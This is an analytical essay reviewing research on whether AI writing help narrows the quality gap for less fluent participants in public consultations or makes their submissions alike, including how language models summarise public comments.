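# AI writing help for less fluent participants: does it equalize their voices or make them alike?

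## What is AI writing help meant to fix when people submit their views in writing?

Governments, researchers and AI companies often ask people for their views in writing. US federal agencies invite comments on proposed rules and answer the significant ones before a rule becomes final. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, gathered 42.3 million of these comments from 44 agencies over ten years. The British government holds around 500 public consultations a year at an estimated cost of £20 million, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a government page about Consult, its software for analysing the responses. To save time and money, officials increasingly leave the first reading to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. At least ten US agencies do this, by the count in *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen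 Voices*. Britain plans to roll out Consult across government in 2027, according to the tool's sign-up page, *Consult* (2026).

Participants can use language models too. Writing assistance here means any use of a language model to correct, rewrite, complete or draft a participant's text. Its advocates hope that people will no longer lose influence because they write poorly. Its critics expect submissions to all sound alike and, worse, all argue alike.

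### From a view to a decision

Suppose a city council proposes to ban food carts within 100 metres of the railway station. A street vendor writes, "I am 11 years at the station. People buy in the morning before the train, 100 metre away nobody comes. Also I clean there." A lawyer also objects, writing that the ban is disproportionate, that the taxi rank causes the crowding according to the council's own traffic survey, and that permits restricted to off-peak hours would achieve the same thing at less cost. A language model condenses their comments and several thousand others into a two-page summary that includes the sentence "Respondents questioned the proportionality of the ban and proposed off-peak permits; some traders expressed concern about income." The council drops the ban and adopts off-peak permits. The vendor still loses her trade because she sells during the morning rush. Her comment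 included this, the one fact that counted against the lawyer's proposal, but the summary left it out.

Fluency could have changed this result at several points, starting when the vendor had to put her view in writing. She may know that most of her takings come before nine and that her regulars have ten minutes between bus and train, but she didn't write this down, and even a fair reader can't recover what she left out.

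The model then had to read the text. One prompt in *When Models Disagree* (2026), a paper on language models that classify public comments, requires "Support" or "Oppose", a main argument of one or two words, a one-sentence version of that argument, the type of submitter and a confidence level. The lawyer's comment already contains a suitable label, proportionality. The vendor's could be labelled income, location or cleanliness, and the model has to infer how the morning trade relates to the 100 metres.

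The next step was the summary, which has to leave out most of what people wrote. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) considers a similar case in which a city council summarises comments on a development plan. He argues that AI developers typically train summarisation models on news articles and government reports, so a model may misread or overlook informal comments and favour people with more formal education. He bases this argument on how the models are built, not on a measurement.

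Finally, some kinds of writing oblige officials to act more than others. Spangher and colleagues found that law firms devote 67% of their claims to legal issues and industry devotes 63% to economic ones. US agencies have to justify their rules on legal and economic grounds. Individuals spread their claims across the environment, health, fairness and many other issues, which makes their comments harder to answer collectively.

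Articulateness bias means giving a view more or less weight because of how well it is written rather than what it says. Under this definition, the lawyer could still deserve more weight on some points, since the traffic survey is evidence and the vendor offered none about crowding. A clean test would compare outcomes for the same content in good and bad prose. In practice, prose and content are hard to separate, because a well-organised text also shows how its reasons connect, which could count as either. Bias about who is speaking is a separate problem. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, found that models summarised identical comments slightly less faithfully under the label "street vendor" than under "financial analyst". The two biases may still interact, since in an exploratory analysis the difference between the labels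 tended to be smaller for better-written comments.

Institutions had their own ways of writing long before language models, and Sharoff points out that they may disregard people who do not know these conventions. He suggests that AI could help by turning a personal story into a structured argument that officials can take up. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), whose experiment in *Whose voice counts?* covers US public comments, describe an "accessibility gap" that such help might narrow, but they add that well-resourced groups may be better placed to exploit that help. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on a large crowdsourcing platform already reported using language models for open-ended survey answers.

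### How much the model supplies

The forms of assistance differ mainly in how much of the content comes from the model. With grammar correction, the vendor writes everything and the model only fixes errors, such as changing "100 metre" to "100 metres". With rewriting, she still provides a complete text, and the model recasts the sentences and perhaps reorders them, but her reasons should stay the same. Autocomplete proposes the next words as she types. It may contribute fewer words than a rewrite, but it can suggest a reason before she has reached her own. With drafting from notes, she enters "11 years, morning trade, I clean" and the model supplies the sentences, the links between them and quite possibly further arguments. The model contributes most when it drafts from a bare rating. She reports only that her support for the ban is 10 out of 100, and the model supplies every reason in the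 resulting comment.

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) uses a different order. It places autocomplete right next to fully human writing, followed by generation from a simple prompt, from a detailed prompt and through conversation. That scale is based on how a text was produced. This section places autocomplete after rewriting because, in a consultation, it matters more whose reasons the text contains.

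Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured part of this range in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In June and July 2025, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals, and Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o produced a second version from the writer's rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The writers could edit the result. Readers who did not know about the AI then scored both versions on qualities such as clarity, confidence and optimism. Averaged over 20 scales from 0 to 100, the AI version shifted scores by 10.5 points when the model had only a rating and by nearly as much, 10.2 points, when it had bullet points. With a full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points when the model was told to "improve" it and 4.8 when told to "rewrite" it. Some of this shift was welcome, such as the gains in clarity. The experiment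 did not cover grammar correction or autocomplete.

The name of a form of help, such as "grammar correction", also describes only what the participant asked for, which may differ from what the model does. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models changed the meaning of student essays even when told to correct only the grammar.

### Two hypotheses and four measurements

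The equalizer hypothesis is that when everyone has the same assistance, weaker writers gain more than stronger ones, which narrows the gap in quality between them. The homogenizer hypothesis is that assistance makes different people's texts more alike in style, in the reasons they give or in the position they take. Both can be true of the same texts, though people often present them as rival predictions. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes how individual texts may improve while variation across people falls. To find out which effects have occurred, a study has to measure four things, and most studies measure one or two.

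The quality gap is the difference in rated writing quality between weaker and stronger writers. An average improvement doesn't show whether the gap has changed. If assistance adds 15 points to everyone's score, all the texts improve but the gap stays the same.

Measuring the spread between texts requires a different measure, usually mean pairwise similarity. A program converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then scores how close each pair of texts is and averages the scores over all pairs. A higher average means the texts are more alike.

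For 100 submissions, that makes 4,950 pairs. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) calculates each essay's average similarity to all the others on its topic, then averages those results over the essays. It repeats the comparison on summaries of the essays' key points, a sensible precaution because similarity between whole texts could come from shared style or shared reasons. Kim and colleagues warn that their own similarity measure captures overlap in topic, not logical consistency, so a comment for the cart ban may well score as similar to one against it.

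AI help can raise the quality of writing without making it more alike. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI raised the quality of student essays by about a third of a standard deviation and had no detectable homogenizing effect. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), which compares 6,875 essays, reports that quality rose while the essays became more alike in some features of structure and more varied in others. A more specific prompt to the same model made the essays more varied in depth of argument instead of more alike.

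Fidelity is how closely an assisted text matches what its author meant to say. Of the four, it is the hardest to measure for less fluent writers, who matter most here. The easy method is to compare the assisted text with what the person wrote alone, which works well for the lawyer. But the vendor's own text conveys her view badly, so a draft that explained her point about the morning trade would seem unfaithful. A fair test needs another record of what she thinks, such as an interview, or her own judgement of the draft.

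A writer's judgement of whether the text matches her view is a safe guide only if her view hasn't changed. If the assistant has persuaded her, she will find that the text matches her view perfectly. Attitude shift, a change in what the writer believes, therefore needs to be measured after writing and separately from the text.

### How one pull produces both effects

A little arithmetic shows why the two hypotheses are so hard to separate. Let *x* be the score of a participant's own text on some scale from 0 to 100, and let *v* be the model's default, the score of the text it would produce without guidance. Suppose that assistance moves every text part of the way towards the default:

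assisted score = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*

Here *m*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the participant's own position that remains after assistance. If two participants have unassisted scores *x*₁ and *x*₂, subtracting one assisted score from the other cancels the term with *v* and leaves *m*(*x*₁ − *x*₂). Every difference therefore shrinks to *m* times its original size, wherever the default lies.

If the scale measures writing quality, with the vendor at 30, the lawyer at 80, a default of 85 and *m* = 0.4, the vendor rises to 63 and the lawyer to 83. The gap falls from 50 points to 20, and nobody is worse off. If the scale instead measures support for a proposal, with three people at 10, 50 and 90, a default of 60 and *m* = 0.8, they move to 20, 52 and 84. The gap between the extremes falls from 80 to 64, the average rises from 50 to 52, and the undecided person now counts as a slight supporter.

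| | Default *v* | Share kept *m* | Own texts | Assisted texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | 85 | 0.4 | 30, 80 | 63, 83 |
| Support for a proposal | 60 | 0.8 | 10, 50, 90 | 20, 52, 84 |

In both rows, the help pulls the two people toward the same default. For quality, this may be welcome, because nearly everyone would like to write more clearly and the default is better than what either person managed alone. Opinions have no such common direction, and the council set out to collect the differences between them. Ideal help would therefore have a low *m* for quality and an *m* of 1 for reasons and stance. Whether any real form of help comes close is an empirical question.

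Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) derive the formula for preferences in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*. In their model, a user sends an AI an imprecise message about what she wants. The AI is given the distribution of preferences in the population and minimises its expected squared error, so its best output is a weighted average of the message and the population mean. The weight on the message, which corresponds to *m*, is σ_A²/(σ_A² + σ_U²), where σ_A² is the variance of preferences the AI assumes and σ_U² is the variance of the noise in the message. As the request becomes more precise, *m* rises from near 0 to near 1. They prove that if everyone uses the AI, the outputs vary less than the underlying preferences, even when the AI is unbiased. They do not model quality, and they assume the user could do the task competently alone, so the row on writing quality is only an analogy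 to their result.

Spangher and colleagues found some evidence of what models write by default in public comments by having them respond to real proposed rules without any participant's view. Of gpt-5-mini's claims, 85.9% recommended modifying the proposal and 5.1% opposed it, compared with 43.8% and 30.4% of human claims. Procedural arguments made up 60.3% of the model's claims and 15.7% of human claims, while arguments from experience made up 0.8% and 5.8%. If writing help pushed comments toward these defaults, the vendor's "nobody comes" would become a request for clearer transitional arrangements.

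Real edits mostly fit the idea that AI pulls writing toward a common default. When Abdulhai and colleagues compared revisions of the same essays, three different models moved the essays in the same direction, while human revisions varied. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers near the bottom of that scale and by 2.6 points for those near the top. Part of this difference could be chance, since a paragraph that readers happened to rate low will tend to score higher on a second measurement, but the overall spread in apparent confidence also narrowed. However, assisted writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political stance, which a single default in the middle of the scale cannot produce, though a separate default for each side of a question could.

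The share *m* may differ between people. In the model of Castro and colleagues, people who find it harder to explain themselves explain less and accept more of the default. Less fluent participants are probably among them, because they have to write to the assistant too. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested 34 open models on requests for writing help and found slightly worse responses to less fluent requests, by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each point of fluency on a four-point scale. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) raises the same possibility for people who seek advice, but its data don't show who the users were. Neither paper measured *m*. If fluency does affect it, the council could record different levels of support from two people who hold the same opinion. If both support a proposal at 90 and the default is 60, the one who keeps nine tenths of her 30-point difference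 from the default would end up at 87, while the one who finds it harder to write and keeps only half would end up at 75, which is 12 points lower.

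## Which weaknesses in writing cost a participant when a model reads the submissions?

Writing help can correct a bias only if it changes the feature that causes it. A spellchecker solves the street vendor's problem if a summary omits her point because she wrote "100 metre", but not if the summary omits it because she never explained why the morning matters.

### Spelling errors, weak arguments and job titles

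Kim and colleagues, who found the small disadvantage for comments labelled "street vendor", published the most direct test of this in April 2026. They gave eight models 182 public comments on two US environmental rule changes, with the instruction "Summarize this public comment". The models, all older than today's leading ones, were GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.3 70B.

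Each model summarised every comment once without a name and 32 times with one. The researchers used sixteen names that signal race and gender, and presented each person once as a financial analyst and once as a street vendor, without changing the comment. Two other language models rated each comment's writing from 1 to 5 on content, organisation, language use, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capitals), and people settled the larger disagreements. For each of the 94 comments in the lower half, the researchers made another 32 versions with added errors such as "enviroment", "three comment" and "he go yesterday". In total, they collected over 106,000 summaries.

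Their main outcome was the similarity in meaning between a summary and the original comment, which averaged 0.77 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They also measured the summary's length, tone and reading level.

| Difference between comments | Difference in similarity | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Added spelling and grammar errors | about 0.001 | experiment |
| "Street vendor" instead of "financial analyst" | 0.010 lower | experiment |
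| One point more for overall writing quality | 0.094 higher | correlation |

The added errors changed none of the four outcomes by more than 0.014 standard deviations, which is too little to notice. Race and gender had no consistent effect. However, a one-point difference in writing quality was associated with a difference in similarity about nine times as large as the difference between the two occupations.

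The result for errors is solid, but it covers only texts with few errors. The researchers added 2 to 2.5 errors per 100 words, while by their own figures native speakers make about 4 and second-language writers about 7. The vendor made two errors in 24 words, or about 8 per 100, and her comment was too short for the sample, which had a minimum of 50 words. Kim and colleagues expect their result to hold for non-native speakers, but they did not test dialect, second-language phrasing or jumbled organisation. *Lost in Translation* examined non-native English in requests for writing help, and attributes the poorer responses more to vocabulary and cohesion than to surface mistakes. If the same is true of summaries, correcting a second-language writer's spelling would leave most of the disadvantage.

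Kim and colleagues conclude that models respond to "argument substance" and not to surface errors. This is a bit too neat, because they count language use as substance but define it as grammatical accuracy and varied sentences. One can calculate from their published test statistics that the rating for organisation, taken alone, accounts for 63% of the variation in similarity between comments. The figure is 61% for content, 52% for vocabulary, 46% for language use and 17% for mechanics. These figures overlap because a comment that scores well on one aspect tends to score well on the others. So the data can't show whether the vendor needs better reasons, a better order or better words, but they do show that spelling is the least promising place to start.

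They also don't show that better writing caused the closer match. The researchers did not adjust this analysis for length, and the higher-rated comments were probably longer, since their summaries were shorter relative to the originals. A tidy comment may also resemble a tidy summary just because both are tidy. A model could extract the point of a muddled comment perfectly, put it in good order, and still get a low similarity score.

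The occupation effect rests on a firmer study design and appeared in all eight models, but part of it may come from the label itself. In both of the street-vendor summaries that Kim and colleagues print, the model repeated the person's job. "Financial analyst" has three more syllables than "street vendor", which in a 100-word summary adds about 0.35 to the school grade that the researchers' readability formula assigns. They found a difference of 0.7 grades. In their most extreme example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that a street vendor had provided no further substantive feedback, but the text under her name was an official notice from the Federal Register, the US government's gazette, not a citizen's argument. Writing help doesn't change anyone's occupation, though polished prose may affect what readers assume about it.

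### Who is missing from a six-sentence summary?

In this experiment, each comment was summarized separately. In a real consultation, a few sentences have to cover thousands of responses, and a short or unclear response might be at a disadvantage that the experiment could not detect.

In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department, held a public consultation on Canada's AI strategy. Over 11,300 people and organisations took part. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the department used Cohere Command A, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash to read the responses and identify common themes, and human reviewers then checked and refined the analysis. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) compared the published summaries on two topics,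 education and public trust, with 5,253 responses. These responses came from 2,861 people, 2,392 of whom responded on both topics.

Mahajan gives each response a coverage score. A program compares the response with each of the six sentences in the official summary, and the score is its similarity to the closest one:

coverage of response *i* = the largest of cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*₁), …, cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*₆)

Here *e*ᵢ is the response, *s*₁ to *s*₆ are the sentences, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is higher when two texts are closer in meaning. The average score was 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust. Mahajan classes participants as "effectively excluded" if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average, which put the cut-offs at about 0.39 and 0.42. By this rule, the education summary excluded 16.9% of participants and the trust summary 15.3%.

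We can learn almost nothing about the summaries from these two percentages. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of cases lie more than one standard deviation below the average. If a better summary doubled everyone's score, the average and the cut-off would double too, and the same people would still count as excluded.

Mahajan sorted the responses into clusters by meaning and found that low scores were concentrated in some of them. Among 193 people who distrusted technology and its oversight, 88.1% scored below the cut-off, as did 78.6% of 173 critics of educational technology. Nobody did in the clusters on workforce skills and on building public trust in AI. Mahajan concludes that the summaries filter out dissent.

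Some of the clusters don't fit that account. Of the 304 people in the cluster "Scepticism towards AI in education", only 0.7% fell below the cut-off. Half of those in "Trust through Transparency and Regulation" did, even though the official summary opens with the statement that public trust depends on "transparency, accountability and robust governance". Either the cluster names are misleading (GPT-4o-mini chose them after reading ten responses from each) or the score depends on something besides what people said. Mahajan's comparison also leaves out the government report's section of overall considerations, which records critics' warnings of ethical, environmental and social harms, so the concerns of a critic with a low score may still appear there.

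The estimates for style are more relevant to less fluent participants. Mahajan compared responses with and without certain features, adjusting for other measured properties of the text. Being in the shortest fifth of responses lowered coverage by 0.039 on education and 0.037 on trust, about a third of the distance between the average and the cut-off. Assertive wording, such as "must" or "essential", raised it by 0.023 and 0.025. Hedged wording, such as "maybe" or "I think", also raised it slightly, by 0.003 and 0.014. Mahajan's discussion contradicts these estimates by listing direct language as a disadvantage.

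The same people tended to score low on both topics. The odds of exclusion on one topic were 6.65 times as high for people excluded on the other. Mahajan takes this as a sign that people keep the same writing style across topics. But their opinions also carry over, and someone who rejects AI in schools will probably reject it elsewhere. The consultation data don't record participants' education or first language, which could help separate the effects of style and opinion.

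### What the coverage score can and cannot detect

The trust summary covers 2,757 responses in six sentences and fewer than 100 words, so it had to leave out most of what people wrote, whether a person or a model drafted it. Mahajan also reports that only 13.2% of participants' key phrases on education survived, but this compares 2,272 phrases from participants with 30 from the summary.

To find out how much coverage six passages could achieve, Mahajan drew six responses at random, used them as a substitute summary and repeated this 2,000 times. These random summaries had an average coverage of 0.565 on education, compared with 0.514 for the official one, and the result for trust was similar. The two kinds of summary also differed in style, which weakens this as evidence against the official one. The random summaries consisted of participants' own writing, with up to three answers joined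 together, while the official sentences averaged about 15 words of administrative prose. Participants' responses may resemble one another more than they resemble a government report simply because members of the public wrote them.

There was also no version written by people alone. Human reviewers had refined the models' analysis before ISED published it, so Mahajan's results can't show whether the models, the reviewers or the limit of six sentences caused the gaps.

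But a high score doesn't mean that a participant's main point survived. The vendor's comment could match the council's sentence about traders' income fairly well, and her coverage would then look acceptable even though her point about the morning trade was missing. Mahajan acknowledges that the score can also drop when a summary keeps a view but turns a vivid complaint into a general statement, and treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion.

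Another problem with the estimate for brevity is that the similarity measure may itself score longer texts as more alike. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports a test that cut each of 20,000 comments, all at least 150 words long, to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The writers, topics and opening words stayed the same, but measured similarity among the comments rose with length, from 0.452 to 0.612 with one widely used program. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), a reanalysis of six million comments, attributes an earlier finding of growing similarity to the same cause.

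*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that length alone is unlikely to shift similarity much. Across 4,410 examples, none of the individual numbers representing a text was strongly related to the text's length. This is weaker evidence than the cutting test, because many small relationships can add up to a large one. It also concerns summaries and paraphrases, which keep most of the original meaning, whereas a comment cut to ten words has lost most of its content. That loss also weakens the cutting test, because a longer excerpt contains more for another text to match.

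Mahajan's main results depend on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a program that none of these works used. The cutting test also compared comments only with each other, not with summary sentences. When Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other programs, 86% to 91% of participants kept the same status, but two unrelated measures that each excluded about 16% of people would agree on about 73% of them by chance. Programs of the same general type could also share a bias toward longer texts.

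It is still unclear whether the score favours formal prose. Assertive responses may have scored higher because the summary reflected their demands better, or because words such as "must" and "essential" are common in policy documents and make any two texts that contain them look alike. To settle this, someone would have to rewrite the responses in a formal style without changing their reasons or length, then score them again against the same summary.

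### Unpopular views and unclear writing

Poor coverage may also have nothing to do with writing. Perhaps summaries leave out opinions because few people hold them, and those people happen to write less clearly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) might seem able to separate the two explanations because it introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 written opinions on ten questions and 4,500 human judgements of summaries. The researchers used these judgements to train a model that scored, from 0 to 1, how well summaries by 18 language models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, represented each opinion.

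For each of two questions, they collected another 1,000 opinions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes received lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. They also used a program to find opinions that were unusual in meaning, and these scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower. When they drew groups of the same size at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size can't explain the result.

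Weak writing could make models represent a participant's views less well, but DeliberationBank does not show whether it does. The paper shows that models represent unusual views less well, but it does not rate how well the opinions were written or compare minority and majority views of equal clarity. It suggests that people who feel they are in a minority write with less confidence or clarity, and supports this with a few examples, including someone who was "not sure" about tariffs and wanted more data. The model that scored how well a summary represented each opinion may also have found clearly written opinions easier to match to a summary, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.5.

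If a summary omits the vendor's point because only a few traders raised it, better writing might make the point easier to notice, but few traders would still have raised it. The council would do better to change the instructions for the summary, for example by asking the model to include reasons that only one or two people gave.

### What help would have to add

Grammar correction will probably help the vendor very little if a model reads her comment, but it may matter more if an official reads it directly. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI in peer review, cites preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate identical scientific content lower when the English seems non-native. It also cites a finding by Kousha and Thelwall that, in many fields, text length and linguistic complexity are more closely associated with ChatGPT's evaluations of research than with those of experts. Replacing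 human readers with models may therefore reduce the penalty for spelling mistakes and increase the penalty for short, plain answers.

Reordering alone might help someone who had written a page of jumbled reasons, but the vendor's 24 words leave little to rearrange. Her comment needs the facts she left out about her early takings and how little time her customers have between bus and train. Those facts could show both a model and an official why off-peak permits would not save her trade.

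Help of this kind does more than correct articulateness bias, because a reader who gives the longer comment more weight is responding to what it says. We don't know how much the participant would gain, since neither Kim and colleagues nor Mahajan added reasons to a comment and then had a model summarise it again. An assistant could ask her for the missing facts, or it could invent plausible ones, in which case the argument may no longer be hers. It could also pad the comment. If length alone raises similarity scores, padding would increase her measured coverage without telling the council anything about the morning train.

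## Does AI help narrow the quality gap between weaker and stronger writers?

Researchers have mostly tested writing help on business emails, essays and job applications, because they can give everyone the same task and grade the results. The belief that AI helps weak writers most comes largely from one such experiment, which began in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without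 knowing which writers had access to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised the average grade by 0.45 standard deviations. It also reduced the differences between writers. People who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second in the group without ChatGPT, where the two grades had a correlation of 0.41, compared with only 0.14 in the group that had it. With ChatGPT, people with low first grades gained one to two points, while people with high first grades stayed at the same level and finished about ten minutes sooner.

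They did this mainly by letting ChatGPT write. A third of the group with access said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited the text, but on average they were active for only 3.3 minutes after pasting it in, and those who spent longer got no better grades. Graders also rated the participants' ChatGPT texts no higher than raw ChatGPT output. Because the same model had written their texts, the texts were about equally good, and *m*, the share of a writer's own score that remains after assistance, was close to zero for most of these people.

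### Two ways to find a narrowing that isn't there

Grades depend partly on luck. When two of Noy and Zhang's graders read the same text, their grades correlated at only 0.44, and writers have good and bad days too. Many people with low first grades will have been unlucky. They probably won't be as unlucky the second time, so the group's average will rise even if nobody has improved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

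Suppose 100 people write equally well and deserve a score of 50, but luck adds or subtracts 10 points each time. On the first task, half of them score 40 and half score 60. Everyone then writes a second text with an assistant that adds 5 points. Good and bad luck cancel out within each half this time, so both halves average 55.

| | First text | Second text without AI | Second text with AI | Change from first text with AI | Real effect of AI |
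|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low first score | 40 | 50 | 55 | +15 | +5 |
| High first score | 60 | 50 | 55 | −5 | +5 |

The writers in this example have equal ability, and the assistant helps them all equally. Comparing only their first texts with their assisted ones would still make it look as if the assistant had closed a 20-point gap. A control group that writes both texts without AI exposes the error, because its low and high scorers both move to 50 on the second text.

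Noy and Zhang had a control group, so regression to the mean can't explain their result. The narrowing may even have been larger than they measured, because some good writers in both groups scored low by chance, which blurred the difference between weak and strong writers.

The student experiment by Forster, Kee and Li (2025), in *Data for the project "From digital divide to equity-enhancing diffusion"*, is more vulnerable to chance variation between essays. Each of 170 students wrote one essay with AI and one without, and computer-aided analysis of the essays showed that everyone benefited but less skilled writers gained more. A student's gain is the difference between the two essays. If the unaided essay also determines who counts as less skilled, a student who writes it on a bad day will look both weak and greatly helped. Less skilled writers would then seem to gain more even if AI helped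 everyone equally. Researchers can avoid this by sorting the students with a separate, earlier test.

The gap can also appear to narrow because the rating scale has an upper limit. Suppose an assistant makes every text two points better on a scale that ends at 7. A text that deserved a 3 now gets a 5, but one that deserved a 6 can only get a 7. The measured gap shrinks from three points to two, although both texts improved equally. A control group doesn't solve this, because the assisted texts are the ones that hit the limit.

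This could have affected Noy and Zhang's result, since their scale ended at 7 and their best writers' grades stayed flat. But a simpler explanation is that the best writers may also have handed in ChatGPT's text, which was about as good as what they would have written themselves.

### Sorting people by education

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, avoided the problem of a noisy first grade by comparing people with different levels of education. The less educated group had finished high school and completed less than half of any further degree, while the more educated group had completed more than half of one. Between September and November 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina read an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store. They had to work out the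 cause from a short report and reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half of the participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

Without the AI assistant, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. Access to the assistant raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, which narrowed the gap by about three quarters, to 0.139. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. The remaining gap could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

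Content counted for two thirds of the grade and writing for one third, and the gap narrowed in both. GPT-5-mini graded the texts. Two economics students also graded a tenth of them by hand, without knowing that some participants had used AI, and their grades correlated with the model's at above 0.9. This is some evidence that GPT-5-mini didn't simply favour prose by another OpenAI model.

The scale's maximum score may have hidden a little of the more educated group's gain, since 21% of them reached it with AI, compared with 13% of the less educated. But this can't explain the whole result. The gap shrank by a similar amount when an independent researcher had a model compare the texts in pairs and calculated chess-style ratings, which have no maximum.

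This is better evidence than a well-known Boston Consulting Group result that Cruces and colleagues cite, in which AI improved the work of initially weaker consultants by about 43% and that of the stronger half by about 17%. If these figures compare people with their own earlier scores, luck in the earlier scores inflates the weaker group's gain and lowers the stronger group's. Percentages also exaggerate the contrast, because a gain of 10 points is 25% for someone who starts at 40 but only 14% for someone who starts at 70.

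The chat logs from Argentina suggest why a small gap might remain. More and less educated users both sent about three messages on average, and around two thirds of users asked the assistant to draft the reply. But the more educated gave it more detailed instructions and were more likely to mix its text with their own, while the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in its text unchanged. These are only correlations, and Forster and colleagues found no evidence that skilled writers used AI in more sophisticated ways. If the pattern is real, the people who most need help expressing their views are also the most likely to submit the model's words as their own without editing them.

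### When people choose for themselves

Cruces and colleagues gave participants a free AI assistant and a short tutorial, and 84% of those with access used the assistant. Outside an experiment, some people will have better tools or more practice, and others won't use AI at all.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Whose ChatGPT?*, looked for such differences in 1,140,328 posts that 16,791 students at a US public university wrote for course assignments between 2021 and 2024. They used a program to measure the posts' readability, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity, and compared posts from before ChatGPT with those from the first half of 2023 and with those from October 2023 to March 2024.

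Before ChatGPT, students from abroad, from non-English-speaking homes, or with low writing scores on entry lagged behind their peers by 0.043 to 0.209 standard deviations, depending on the group and the measure. By the last period, they had improved by an average of 0.088 standard deviations more than their peers, enough to close some of the gaps and reverse others.

Students from richer families mostly seem to have gained more. Among those with a language disadvantage, students from low-income families improved by 0.025 standard deviations less than the rest, and students whose parents had not attended college improved by 0.015 less. Yu and colleagues call this a digital divide. But these average differences are very small, and some individual comparisons went the other way. The results are a reason to check whether richer participants benefit more from AI help in consultations, but they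 don't show that AI has made poorer students worse off.

Regression to the mean is not a serious problem here, because the researchers sorted students by language background and by scores from before they had taken any classes. It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT caused the change. Yu and colleagues did not measure who used it, and every student could have done so, which leaves no control group. Someone who grew up speaking another language may well catch up after two years of classes in English, even without a chatbot. The larger improvement in the later period is consistent with both the spread of ChatGPT and more practice.

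These measures also differ from a reader's judgement. One of them counts clauses, so the vendor could raise her score by adding a clause that explained nothing about the morning trade. Yu and colleagues found no significant change in grades, though they point out that forum posts usually count for little in a course grade.

Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, report a similar change among researchers. In over a million scientific abstracts, native and non-native English speakers became more alike in how varied their vocabulary was after ChatGPT's release, with non-native speakers gaining most on every measure. The study inferred who was a native speaker from the origin of the author's name. This must misclassify many people, such as Americans with Chinese surnames, but random errors of this kind would make a real convergence harder to see. As in the student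 data, nobody recorded which authors had used AI.

### Small suggestions and long ones

Less fluent writers may also gain more from some forms of help than from others. Between January and August 2023, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 131 people to write three argumentative texts of at least 250 words each. Participants had no help with one text, could ask GPT-3 to suggest the next sentence in another, and could ask it for the next paragraph in the third. Two people rated the quality from 1 to 7.

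Paragraph suggestions raised the average rating by 0.18 points, while sentence suggestions lowered it by 0.29. People who said they did not write regularly gained 0.53 points from paragraph suggestions, compared with 0.07 for regular writers. The estimated effect on professional writers was negative but not statistically significant, and the sample included only about seven of them.

Regression to the mean and a ceiling effect are both unlikely explanations for the narrower gap here. Weaker writers were identified by how they described their own writing habits, not by a grade that luck could have affected, and the average text scored around the middle of the scale, which left stronger writers room to improve. The result suggests that occasional writers benefit most when the model supplies a lot of text. Dhillon and colleagues think that single sentences may interrupt a writer's train of thought,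 while a paragraph offers a structure to work with. GPT-3 may also have written poor sentences, and today's models might not lower the quality at all.

The sample included few people like the vendor. Only one of the 131 participants described themselves as not fluent in English, about nine in ten had a college or graduate degree, and the researchers had excluded applicants with the lowest scores on a trial task. The participants who did "not write regularly" were probably educated people out of practice rather than people who struggle with English.

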